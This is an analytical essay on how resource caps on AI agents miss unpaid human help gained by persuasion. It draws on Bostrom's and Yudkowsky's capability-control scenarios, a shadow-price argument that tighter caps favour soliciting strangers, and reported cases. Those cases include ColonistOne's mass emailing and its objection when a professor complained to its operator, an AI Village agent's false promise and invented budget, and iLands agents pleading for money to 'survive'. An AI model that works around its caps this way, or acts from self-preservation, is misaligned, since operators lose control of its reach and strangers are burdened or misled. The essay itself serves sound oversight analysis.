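# Counting unpaid human help under resource caps on AI agents

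## What a resource cap is for, and what counts as persuaded volunteer labor

A resource cap is a fixed limit on an AI agent's use of certain listed resources, such as money, computing time or calls to other software. Designers set caps partly to control costs and partly for safety. The safety reasoning is that an agent with few resources can do little damage, whatever its goals are. But people sometimes work for agents without pay, and the usual cap doesn't count that work.

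In a hypothetical case, a small charity gives an agent an email account and a budget of 100 dollars a month to plan the re-wetting of a drained peat bog. The agent drafts a plan, collects the addresses of forty hydrologists from university websites and writes to each of them, saying truthfully that it is an AI and asking what is wrong with the draft. Most ignore it and a few send a line or two. One, who has worked on bogs for twenty years, spends two hours marking up the draft and points out that the main dam is in the wrong place. If a consultant with that experience charges 150 dollars an hour, the agent has obtained 300 dollars' worth of advice, three times its monthly budget. Its accounts for the day show only the cost of generating the forty emails, perhaps a dollar.

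A real agent has done something similar. ColonistOne, which costs its creator about 80 to 100 dollars a month, sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics between June and September 2026 and got replies from about 60 researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*.

Nobody in the bog story has done anything wrong. The hydrologist may have enjoyed herself, and the bog gets a better dam. But the 100-dollar cap failed to limit how much expertise the agent could bring to a problem, though whoever chose it probably thought it would.

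### Agents, principals and caps

Definitions of "AI agent" vary a lot, as AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* acknowledges. It defines an agent as a text generator whose output goes straight into another program as an instruction, whereas a chatbot's output appears in a window for someone to read. The other program might run a web search, delete a file or buy a sofa on the user's credit card. Its result comes back as text, and the model writes the next instruction. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. In the bog case, the other program is an email client, and some of the text that comes back is a hydrologist's opinion.

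An agent's principals are those whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Here they include the charity, which is the operator that set up the agent and pays for it, and any staff member who types requests to it, who is a user. The hydrologist is not a principal. She can advise the agent or tell it to stop contacting her, but she has no say over its task or budget, and she has probably never heard of the cap.

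A resource cap usually combines several limits. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), calls to outside services, web searches, computing time and dollars, among others. A ledger keeps a running record of what the agent has used. Software compares the ledger with the cap and halts the agent when it reaches a limit.

The everyday reason for a resource cap is to limit spending. Ye and Tan open with a team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000.

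The safety reason is older and more ambitious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which restricts what it wants to do (EA Forum, *Capability control method*). According to a summary from the technology think tank IEET, Bostrom thought either kind has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain the system afterwards.

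A resource cap belongs to the first family, and its main advantage is that nobody has to know the agent's goals to apply it. Those goals are hard to discover, because a model may describe them wrongly, or behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. It is much easier to check that the agent has spent 41 dollars, and that figure is accurate even if the charity has completely misjudged the agent's goals. But a cap depends on everything that makes the agent more able reaching it by a route where somebody is counting. This is true of rented computing power and of a dataset the agent buys, but not of the two hours of bog expertise.

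*Superintelligence 13*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that most capability control methods seem only to stall a superintelligence, without giving anyone a safe way to use it fully, and compares them to slowing down AI research. This criticism seems right if caps are meant as a final answer. It matters less for an agent that plans bogs on 100 dollars a month, because the charity wants the cap mainly to keep the agent small.

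### Four ways to get a person to help

An agent that needs a human being to do something can get that help in four main ways, and they leave different traces.

| Why the person does the work | Example | Record of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The agent hires a hydrologist through a freelancing site | Yes, in the agent's ledger |
| An order from someone with authority | The charity's director tells an employee to check the agent's maps | Only in the charity's payroll |
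| Deception | The agent poses as a student with a thesis due on Friday | None |
| Persuasion or a plain request | The agent says what it is and asks | None |

Persuaded volunteer labor, the kind in the bottom row, is unpaid work that a person does for an AI's project because the AI asked for it or talked them into it. An AI's project includes any task that an operator has given the agent, so the bog plan counts as one.

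Paid help is easy to count because the money goes through a metered channel, a route such as a payment account or a paid service where software records each use. Help that someone orders an employee to give is harder to count. The employee draws the same salary whether she checks the maps or not, so her hours add nothing to the agent's recorded use. But a principal decided to use those hours, knows about it and can reverse the decision, which makes the order much like raising the budget. This is less reassuring if the agent persuaded the director to give the order, because the employee's hours then also began with a solicitation (a request by an AI that a person do something for it), in this case made to her boss.

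The accounts record zero for help obtained by deception and for help obtained by persuasion. A workable test for telling them apart is whether the person would stop helping on learning the truth. A hydrologist who thinks she is helping a struggling student would presumably be annoyed to find there was no student, but one who knew from the first line that she was writing to an AI has not been misled about that. Some cases are less clear. The bog agent never told the hydrologist that it had written to thirty-nine other people, and she might not have helped had she known.

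The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A developer can forbid an agent to lie, and can train and test it for honesty. If that succeeds completely, it eliminates the help in the third row of the table but not the help in the fourth, because an honest agent can still collect free expert advice.

An agent doesn't need to be especially persuasive to get help from people. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Julien Danjou describes a cold email from an agent that had no customers and a small budget from a researcher in Arizona. He judged the email by whether it respected the reader's time and offered useful information, decided that it passed where many humans fail, and invited the agent to write again in a few weeks. The agent received attention more than labor, but ordinary good manners were enough to get it.

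The word "work" in the definition is hard to apply in some cases. Reading a message and refusing is not work in any useful sense. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) describes how an agent asked Adrian Barnett, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, for data on potentially fraudulent papers. Barnett declined because the data were sensitive and he could not know where they would end up. Had he agreed, attaching the file would have taken him a minute, but it might have given the agent the product of months of someone's effort. Any scheme that counts only the hours spent helping the agent will badly underestimate such help.

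Some agents also ask for money. Donations are unpaid help too, but they arrive through a payment account, so a designer who wants to count them can use existing tools.

The words "because the AI asked" also matter, since they exclude work the agent didn't request. If the hydrologist had published her thoughts on dams last year and the agent had found them online, it would have learned the same thing, but nobody would have worked on its behalf.

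### The user in a chat and the stranger in an inbox

It matters a lot whether the helper is a user in the middle of a chat or a stranger who gets an email.

The user who starts a conversation with a chatbot is normally a principal, and most of her effort is for herself. When the chatbot suggests that she run a command and paste back the error message, she is fixing her own computer, and her ten minutes shouldn't count as labor for the AI. Her effort becomes persuaded volunteer labor when it serves something other than what she came for, for example if the chatbot asks her to post its writings on a forum so that other people will read them. The distinction depends on whose project it is, and the transcript may not be enough to decide that, since she may by then regard the project as her own.

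There is little doubt on this point with the stranger, since she had no project until the email came. But her help is harder to observe than a chat user's. The company that runs a chatbot can log both sides of a chat, because they pass through its servers. In the bog case, the charity has only the emails. It has no record of the two hours, or of the colleague the hydrologist asked about peat depth. Much of a chat user's help also happens away from the screen, but the company can at least see the request, the user's agreement and often the reported results in one place.

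Chatbots and agents with email accounts also find helpers differently. A chatbot can ask only the people who use it, although a popular one has many users. An agent with an email account can choose whom to approach, including by expertise, and works quickly. AI Weirdness received six emails from an agent within a minute, a rate that would come to 8,640 a day. But all those emails go through an account that the operator controls, so the operator can count them or close the account. Requests inside a chat are harder to ration because they are mixed in with the answers that the user wanted.

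### Human helpers in Yudkowsky and Bostrom

People worried about AI using unpaid human helpers before AI agents could send email. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, imagined how a superhuman AI with only an internet connection might acquire physical machinery. The AI works out which DNA strings produce proteins with particular functions and emails the strings to laboratories that make DNA to order. Then it finds at least one person online "who can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into receiving the vials and mixing them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky guessed at a turnaround of about a week and made clear that the whole sequence was imaginary.

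The human spends only a few minutes mixing vials in a beaker, but the plan can't proceed without that work. Of the three methods on the list, only payment would be recorded in a ledger. (Blackmail has no row in the table above, but like deception, it involves no payment and existing rules already forbid it.) The list omits people who know exactly who is asking and agree to help. That is reasonable for this story, since few people would knowingly mix those vials, but people might knowingly agree to the many errands that are less alarming.

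Yudkowsky would not have put much faith in a cap. In his chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argues that the one indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt people, and that no auxiliary defense is safe without it. A cap works regardless of the AI's goals, so on this view it could only be a backup.

Bostrom, who co-edited that volume, retold the vial scenario in *Superintelligence* and added that finding a gullible internet user and talking them through simple instructions takes no more than human intelligence. The book names social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists escaping human control and getting support among the uses of this superpower. Bostrom's own table describes recruiting human support as a way to draw on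 external resources, which is very close to the idea that a resource cap should include such support.

Yet the book's chapter on control discusses resources and people separately. It covers slow hardware and scarce memory under "stunting", and contact with people under "boxing", which means confining the AI and its messages. Bostrom warns that disconnecting a machine from the internet does not make it safe while its human guards still talk to it. One remedy the book considers is to let the AI answer only yes or no.

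Today's resource caps resemble the stunting half of this scheme. They limit what the agent consumes but do not, by themselves, restrict whom it talks to. A strict box would defeat the purpose of most agents. The charity, for example, gave its agent an email account so that it could write to people. If designers allow that contact, can they make the cap count the unpaid help that comes from it?

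## How a cap counts, and why unpaid help is not counted

A cap can count anything that someone has listed and found a way to measure. The hydrologist's two hours go uncounted first because they are not on the list. This is easy to see in Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* framework, which writes out as formulas what most agent software leaves implicit.

### One cap, step by step

A contract in this framework is a specification that software can enforce. It states what the agent receives, what it must deliver, which tools it may use, how much it may consume, how long it has, what counts as success and what ends the work early.

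The part about consumption is a list of resources, each with a unit and a budget. Ye and Tan's examples include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars of external cost. They write b_i for the budget of resource i, and c_i(t) for the amount of it that the agent has used by time t. The agent is within its cap as long as

c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource i.

An agent can't trade one resource for another, so it must stop once it has used up its web searches, even if it has 90,000 tokens left. The software that checks the ledger runs outside the agent and doesn't depend on its cooperation, but it may stop the agent late because providers report a call's token count only after the call finishes. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

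If the bog agent worked under such a contract, each of its forty emails would add some tokens, one call to the email service and about two and a half cents. The hydrologist's comments arrive some days later. If they ran to 1,500 words, reading them would add roughly 2,000 tokens. Her two hours of work would add nothing else, and a rambling complaint of the same length would add the same amount.

Ye and Tan distinguish the input an agent receives from the resources it consumes while processing that input, and they budget only the resources. This is sensible for most inputs. For example, nobody would want to count the months programmers spent writing code against the budget of the agent that reviews it. The hydrologist's comments also reach the agent as input, so her work on them isn't counted either, although she wrote them only because the agent asked.

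### A delegate without a budget line

Large tasks often involve several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, splits up the work and gives each of the others a subcontract that specifies a task, a budget and criteria for success. If an agent with a cap of 100,000 tokens could create ten assistants with 100,000 tokens each, its cap would do little to limit the total number of tokens used.

Ye and Tan close the loophole with what they call a conservation law. For each resource, the consumption of all the agents together must stay within the budget B of the whole system:

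c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n ≤ B.

The ten assistants therefore share the original 100,000 tokens. The orchestrator typically keeps 10 to 15% in reserve, and any tokens an assistant doesn't use return to the pool. Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with one agent gathering material, a second analyzing it and a third writing the report. They found no violations.

Like a subcontract, the email to the hydrologist sets a task, encloses the draft plan and explains what a useful answer would be. But it has no budget, because she uses none of the agent's tokens. Suppose three software assistants use 30,000, 25,000 and 20,000 tokens, for a total of 75,000. If a hydrologist joins them, the total rises only by the tokens used to write to her and read her reply. It is the same whether she works for two hours or two hundred, provided her reply is no longer. The conservation law still holds and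 an auditor would find nothing wrong with the figures, even though more total effort has gone into the plan.

The law also covers assistants that create their own assistants, since each new assistant draws on the budget of the one that created it. People delegate too, but when the hydrologist asked her colleague about peat depth, the colleague's time didn't count against any budget.

### What counts is a design choice

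These formulas could include a term for human hours. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mostly tokens, from the external budget that its actions commit in the world. Its simulated warehouse has limits on dollars, weeks and "item-weeks" of storage space. An hour of a hydrologist's time is no more unusual a unit than an item-week, though it is much harder to observe.

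Designers also decide what to leave out of the count. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six problems at a time and one shared budget of actions. Running a program or a calculator to solve or check a problem uses one unit, even if the program crashes. Routine file operations don't count, nor do commands that record which problem the agent is working on. After the budget runs out, the agent can still tidy up and submit its answers.

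These are good rules for a test of problem-solving, since counting file saves would only add noise. They count a command only if it runs computation that helps to solve or verify a problem. An email asking a mathematician for the proof runs hardly any computation, so a literal reading of the rules would exempt it. This can't distort a benchmark made of self-contained puzzles, but an operator who used the same rules for an agent with an email account would exempt the most valuable action available to it.

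Prices can also leave unpaid help uncounted. To compare search agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, add the cost of tokens to the cost of tool calls, which is the number of calls to each tool times its price per call. A free tool adds nothing to that total however often the agent uses it, and a volunteer's help is also free. Their budgets, however, limit the number of calls to each tool, so they count the use of free tools too. If an agent sent forty emails, a limit of this kind would count the forty messages but not the replies.

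Some evidence suggests that agents shift their effort toward whatever the budget leaves out. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete office-style tasks within a fixed number of steps, where one step could contain several calls to other software. With 32 steps allowed, the trained agents made about 1.5 or 1.6 calls per step. With only 10 steps, three of the trained versions made about 1.9. An agent whose training ignored the budget stayed at about one call per step throughout. The instructions recommended combining calls, so the agents were not doing anything underhand. Still, the cap on steps led them to fit more calls into each step, which the designers of a cap may or may not want.

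### Why the cutoff has to be hard

Current results don't support telling an agent its budget and trusting it to comply. Lin and colleagues recorded agents and then asked five leading models, at each point in the record, how much more budget the task would need. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, they still put the chance of success above 70% when 60% of the budget had been used.

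Training helps models stay within a token budget. Before training, the larger of Lamb and colleagues' two models did so in fewer than half of its attempts, even though it was given its remaining budget at every turn. Rewards that penalized exceeding the budget improved compliance a great deal, but no method achieved perfect compliance across all budgets and tasks.

In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs used up a budget of 5 million tokens, and the surrounding software had to stop them. Another agent stopped too early. It submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent.

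Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets in real use. We can't infer from these cases how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them, but they recurred in many independently developed projects. A monitor that halts the agent from outside is therefore worth having. However, it can only enforce limits on the totals it tracks, so even perfect enforcement would not limit the hydrologist's unpaid help.

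### Paying people leaves a record

When an agent pays for human help, the records can be excellent. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened in February 2026. Agents can post tasks through software connections, and the site holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after supplies ran low.

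Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 task listings publicly visible on one day. Each listing included a price, the time of posting, the number of workers wanted and an identifier for the poster. The site's server assigns the identifier, and the identifier's first letters show whether the listing came from a web browser or through a software connection. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through a software connection. The median price was 25 dollars per worker.

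These records don't reliably show whether a person or a program is hiring, because a person can use a software connection and a program can operate a browser. The site's own field for the type of poster read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through software. This hardly matters for a resource cap. Applying the cap requires the amount and the account it came from, so a 25-dollar payment counts the same whoever wrote the listing.

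Even on this site, some work goes unpaid. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and never heard back, so the poster got the follow without paying. This is closer to deception than to volunteering, because an applicant expects to be paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired, which fits the same pattern but could have innocent explanations. In these cases the payment records show zero, as they would for the hydrologist, although the site at least has the listing and the applications.

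### What an hour of free help costs

Asking for help does cost the agent something, and a little algebra shows how much. Suppose it sends n messages, each costing c dollars in metered resources. A share r of the recipients help (the helping rate), and each helper gives t hours on average. (From here on, t means hours of help and c means dollars per message.) The agent spends n × c dollars and receives n × r × t hours. Dividing the first by the second, n cancels out:

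metered cost of one hour of help = c / (r × t).

In an invented example, each message costs 10 cents, enough to pay for a little research on the recipient. Two in every hundred recipients help, and each gives half an hour. An hour of help then costs 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 10 dollars. The charity's 100 dollars pays for 1,000 messages, which bring in 20 helpers and 10 hours of work. The same budget would pay for 2 hours of work from someone hired at 50 dollars an hour.

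The result is sensitive to all three quantities, as these equally invented variations show.

| Cost per message | Helping rate | Time per helper | Metered cost of an hour | Hours for 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 2% | 30 minutes | 10 dollars | 10 |
| 10 cents | 0.2% | 30 minutes | 100 dollars | 1 |
| 10 cents | 2% | 5 minutes | 60 dollars | 1.7 |
| 1 cent | 2% | 30 minutes | 1 dollar | 100 |

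In the second and third rows, the agent would do better to hire. If each message costs 10 cents and each helper gives half an hour, asking for help is cheaper than hiring at 50 dollars an hour only if more than 0.4% of the people asked help. A real agent may well exceed that rate. ColonistOne's reply rate from researchers was just under 3%, although a reply need not contain any help.

The formula leaves out the cost of dealing with the replies. If reading and answering each helper's comments costs another 50 cents, an hour in the first row costs 11 dollars instead of 10.

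A bigger problem is that it treats all hours as equal. If twenty strangers spend half an hour each, perhaps fifteen of them will point out the same misplaced dam. Volunteers also work on what interests them, rather than on what the client needs, as a hired consultant would. So 10 free hours are probably not five times as useful as 2 paid ones. But some of the people who answer such emails would never have taken the job at 50 dollars an hour.

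### Why a tighter cap makes free help more attractive

The natural response to an agent that seems too capable is to cut its budget. This can make the agent keener on volunteers.

The reasoning uses an idea from economics called the shadow price, which is the value of having one more unit of a limited resource. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, apply it to tokens. Their agent tries to maximize its reward J for doing the task while keeping its cost C within a budget B. They combine the two aims in one expression,

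J − λ × (C − B),

where λ, the shadow price, is the extra reward that one more token would bring. If the agent finishes with tokens to spare, another token is worth nothing to it and λ is zero. If the budget runs out first, λ is positive, and each token has to justify its cost. Cao and colleagues propose a controller that allows long reasoning in the first situation and pushes the agent to be brief in the second.

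They don't discuss volunteers, but the same reasoning applies, with the budget in dollars. Suppose the agent can get an hour of expertise by hiring someone for 50 metered dollars or by asking around for 10. Asking has unmetered drawbacks, such as slow replies and bad advice, which we can suppose lower the task score by 8 points. It also saves 40 metered dollars, each worth λ points. Asking is therefore the better choice when 40 × λ is greater than 8, or when λ is above 0.2.

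An agent with plenty of money has a λ of zero and hires the consultant. If its budget is cut enough that λ passes 0.2, the agent does better by writing to strangers for help instead. These figures are also invented, but a tighter budget favors unpaid help whenever asking uses less of the metered budget than hiring and each further dollar buys the agent less than the one before. The cap may weaken the agent, as the operator intended, but it may also make the agent rely more on help the operator can't count.

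This assumes an agent that economizes well. Today's agents often don't, and an agent that economizes poorly will not calculate a shadow price and act on it. Wang and colleagues compared how models divided a budget among six problems with the best division the researchers could work out from the same models' results on single problems. The models' divisions were worse in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

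Training that rewards an agent for staying within budget, like that of Lamb and colleagues, will favor any behavior that keeps the counted total low. If the training tasks included people who answer questions for free, the agent would presumably learn to ask them. Operators can unintentionally have the same effect if they keep only the agents that finish with low counted totals, since those may be the ones that are good at asking for help.

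### Cheaper AI and a fixed number of dollars

A dollar cap also loosens as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

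If the price of a 10-cent message fell 13-fold in a year, 100 dollars would pay for 13,000 messages. At the same helping rate, those messages would bring in 130 hours of free work, up from 10 a year earlier. Asking for help would then cost less than hiring someone at 50 dollars an hour, even if only three people in ten thousand helped. If the price fell only 5-fold, 100 dollars would still bring in 50 hours.

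The helping rate would probably not stay the same. Every other agent's messages get cheaper too and reach the same inboxes, so people who liked the first such email may delete later ones unread. Some costs, such as email service fees, need not fall as fast. A bog plan also needs only a limited number of hydrologists, and the agent would have contacted most of them long before message 13,000.

Cheaper AI also reduces the need for help. An agent whose dollar buys 13 times as much can check its own arithmetic and read the whole literature on peat. Its budget may then stop being a constraint and λ may fall back to zero, which would remove the reason to ask people for things the agent can do itself. The agent would still need people for things only they can supply, such as a walk across the bog, an unpublished dataset or a signature. The price of hiring someone for those isn't falling 13-fold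 a year, so the gap between the cost of hiring and the cost of asking widens.

A cap in tokens avoids part of this problem. A cap of 100,000 tokens will allow about as many emails next year as it does now, although the emails may be better.

### How far a cap limits free help anyway

A defender of caps can fairly reply that all this recruiting uses metered resources. The agent pays for each message it writes and each answer it reads, so a limit on its spending also limits how many people it can ask. Rearranging the formula shows that a budget of B dollars can bring in at most B × r × t / c hours of free help, even if the agent spends it all on recruiting.

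In some settings this limit is tight. The agent gets little help for its budget if few people respond, if they give only a minute each, or if each helper needs a long exchange of messages before doing anything useful, since every turn uses some of the budget. Time limits can be even stricter. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, the agents had between 30 and 90 seconds to solve a puzzle, which is too little time for a hydrologist to answer an email. A cap on calls to the email service would have a similar effect, if the designer included one.

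The limit is loose when one message reaches many people. A post on a busy forum costs about as much as an email, but thousands may read it, so the cost per person asked drops to almost nothing. The limit is also loose when helpers stay. Suppose one of the 20 volunteers in the worked example puts in another 20 hours over the month. The total rises from 10 hours to 30 without any new requests to strangers, and the metered cost per hour falls to a little over 3 dollars, not counting the cost of reading what she sends. If she brings in friends, the agent pays nothing for those invitations.

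So there is a limit, but the operator can't easily calculate it. The operator chooses B and can measure c, but the helping rate and the hours per helper depend on strangers it has no records of. A new model that writes more persuasive emails could raise both the rate and the hours without any change to the cap.

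## Unpaid help that AI systems have obtained so far

The evidence on unpaid help to AI systems comes mostly from journalists, bloggers and the people who run the agents. It shows that people do help, but it is much weaker on how many hours they give and whether they would have done the same thing if the AI had not asked.

### ColonistOne's letters to researchers

In February 2026 Jack Parnell, an AI engineer in Norfolk, England, gave the agent ColonistOne the job of marketing The Colony, a social network for AI agents. *Introducing ColonistOne*, a post under the agent's name on the EA Forum, gives the agent's job title as chief marketing officer.

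The agent sent 2,150 emails that summer. It told Hindustan Times that in almost every one it began with something that had gone wrong in its own work, then asked a researcher whether it had rediscovered a result from their field and, if not, what it should read. About 50 of the emails were story pitches to journalists.

iXBT Live's *Нейросеть впервые написала промпт человеку* (2026) describes an email of this kind. In August, an AI agent asked Achaz von Hardenberg, an ecologist at the University of Pavia, whether his formulas for estimating the numbers of wild animals would also help to find hidden defects in computer code. It's a reasonable question. If two surveys each record 20 animals and 10 of them appear in both, about 40 animals probably live in the area. Two people checking a program for bugs could use the same arithmetic to estimate how many they have both missed. An expert may see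 at once where the analogy fails, for example because both checkers tend to find the easy bugs, and that could save an outsider days of reading.

ColonistOne could send at most 50 emails a day, and it works only while Parnell has a session running. Between June 1 and September 3, the limit allowed 4,750 emails. ColonistOne sent fewer than half that many, so it must have stayed under the limit on most days.

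At 80 to 100 dollars a month, the agent cost Parnell roughly 250 to 310 dollars over that period. If all of that money had gone on the emails, the cost would have been at most about 15 cents per email and about 5 dollars per researcher who replied. The true figures are probably lower, because the agent also had other work to do. A ledger would show the bill and the number of emails but not the researchers' time. Nobody seems to have recorded that time, so any dollar value put on their help would be a guess.

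The number of people who helped is also uncertain. About 60 people replied, but some were angry, some told the agent not to write again and some tried to break it. By ColonistOne's account, dozens of academics answered its questions in detail. If "dozens" means at least 24, the helping rate was between 1% and 3%.

Whether this saved the agent money depends on how long the helpers spent. At 15 cents an email and half an hour per helper, asking is cheaper than hiring someone at 50 dollars an hour if more than 0.6% of recipients help. If each helper spent only five minutes, the threshold rises to 3.6%, and hiring would have been cheaper.

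It is unclear how much of this Parnell had approved. He called the emailing "rather unexpected" and said he didn't stop it because he wanted to give the agent creative autonomy. Yet the agent had a daily email limit, which suggests that somebody expected it to send a lot. ColonistOne mentioned the limit but didn't explain who set it. When one professor wrote to Parnell about the emails, the agent emailed the professor to object to this "escalation strategy". Parnell seems to have permitted the emails by not stopping them. That is weaker approval than raising a budget, because he never had to decide how much outside expertise the agent should have.

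None of this shows that the agent became more capable. It keeps about 460 memory notes, most of them rules drawn from its own mistakes, so a professor's correction could improve its work for months. Testing this would require comparing its work with and without the corrections, and the detailed session logs that might help are kept for only 30 days.

### An event in a park, with no budget

According to the software developer Willison, AI Village is a public experiment built by Sage, a nonprofit. Several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue a goal while anyone can watch. In 2025 four of them decided to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organizers' account, describes what happened.

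The agents ran for about two hours a day and shared a group chat that visitors could join. They had no money and no telephone, although OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and insisted that it could make calls. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues. One led to negotiations, which ended when the agents learned the price was $7,500. Claude Opus 4 then concluded that somebody would have to phone a public library, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the organizers to ask them to call. Ten minutes later a visitor to the chat offered to call instead, then pointed out that the agents could book online. Eventually the organizers told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park.

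Other visitors coached the agents through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Such help takes a person a minute or two, but it can get an agent an account it could not have opened alone. Visitors also used up the agents' time, for instance by encouraging them to look at cat pictures.

Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for an event on June 18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had asked on Twitter for a host, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. Claude Opus 4 had also emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both said yes. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo explains that she was curious, free that evening and happy to speak in public. She also thought it would be useful to have a precedent of a person responding kindly to a harmless request from an AI.

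Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes on what should happen next. When one branch of the plot made no sense, she got the agents to fix it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had promised her a step-by-step guide for hosts, which never arrived. The promise was false, but she would presumably have come without it, so her help still counts as volunteer labor rather than the result of deception.

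The agents' ledger would have shown their running time, some messages and zero dollars, but not the evening that Schiavo and the audience spent. Attendance is hard to classify because most people would call it an evening out, not work, yet the agents needed an audience to meet their goal.

The counterfactual baseline, or what a person would have done if the AI had not asked, is unusually clear for Schiavo. She didn't know about the event until she saw the tweet, so without it she would have spent the evening some other way. The agents wanted to thank her with food and tried one delivery site after another, but they had no credit card. Then a man from a nearby running group walked over and offered three leftover cheese pizzas. A counting scheme that credited agents with whatever turned up after they tried to get it would have included these pizzas, even though the man had nothing to do with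 the event.

Before a planned follow-up event, Schiavo offered to spend $100 on supplies. Eleos AI Research, a group she works with that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, offered $250. Schiavo meant to buy the supplies herself, so her $100, unlike most donations, would not have passed through an account belonging to the agents.

This event is weak evidence that agents can recruit strangers. Most of those who came were people Schiavo knew or others interested in AI safety, and one attendee flew in from Texas for what was billed as a historic occasion. An unknown agent with the same story might have drawn no audience. The organizers also supplied the person who filmed the event.

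### Two fundraisers a year apart

AI Village has also run two charity fundraisers. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that newer and much more capable agents raised only $510 in 2026. Visitors to the first fundraiser could join the chat to prod and help the agents, but only agents could use the chat during the second. The loss of human help may not explain the whole drop of about $1,500, or three-quarters of the 2025 total.

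But too much else changed between the two years, including the models. AI fundraisers were less of a novelty in 2026, when many people had agents at work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely reached 10 in 2026. The 2026 agents had also just spent a week on websites for AI agents, and they then directed most of their appeals to other AIs, which presumably donate little. Claude Opus alone wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one blogging site for agents. Tekofsky acknowledges that this is not a laboratory experiment and compares it to doing anthropology in a village.

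She thinks donations dropped mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along, since viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. If she's right, the open chat may have raised money by entertaining potential donors, even if the visitors did little useful work. To separate the two effects, the organizers could run several copies of the same agents at once, randomly choose which ones get an open chat, and log what the visitors do.

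In any case the money went to charity, so neither fundraiser increased what the agents could spend on themselves.

### iLands and the budget that gifts can refill

The agents on iLands ask for money to keep themselves running. The platform opened on July 27, 2026, and had more than 81,000 active agents by late September, according to Mint. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026) gives 77,508 for October 23, including agents in a low-power mode. Users can create an agent with a name, purpose and personality without writing code. According to Inc. Russia's summary of an article in *Nature*, an agent uses up tokens as it works and goes dormant when it runs out. Its owner can buy more, or the agent can try to earn them.

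Many of the agents try to earn them by email. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, told 404 Media that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week (Koebler 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). *Nature* reported more than 50. Some asked him questions, but most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. Another agent offered to make a portrait of the AI researcher Toby Walsh for 20 dollars, which it said would help it "survive". An agent also asked the philosopher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*, though that agent may have come from a different platform.

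At first sight, an agent that stops when its tokens run out is under a strict cap. In the earlier notation, its use c(t) would have to stay within a fixed budget b. The condition on iLands is closer to

c(t) ≤ b + g(t),

where b is what the owner has put in and g(t) is everything the agent has obtained from gifts and sales by time t. The ledger can be perfectly accurate, and the software can halt the agent the moment its balance reaches zero. But g(t) depends on how well the agent asks, so b no longer limits how much it can use.

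If an agent spends 10 cents on each email and the typical gift is 20 dollars, it breaks even when one recipient in 200 gives. If more do, each batch of emails pays for a larger one, and the agent can continue until it runs out of people willing to give.

To turn a prepaid balance into a cap, the operator would have to limit the agent's total use, no matter who pays for it. Under a cap of a million tokens a month, the agent should not be able to use more than that even if someone gives it another million. A prepaid balance does control what the owner spends, which may be why people mistake it for a limit on the agent.

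The gifts and sales seem to have been small so far. The founder, Kaixin Tang, estimates that users buy about 80% of their agents' tokens. Even if the agents obtained all the rest themselves, they had on average only a quarter more than their owners paid for. But this could understate how much agents obtain by persuasion, because an owner may buy tokens after the agent pleads for them, and that looks like any other purchase.

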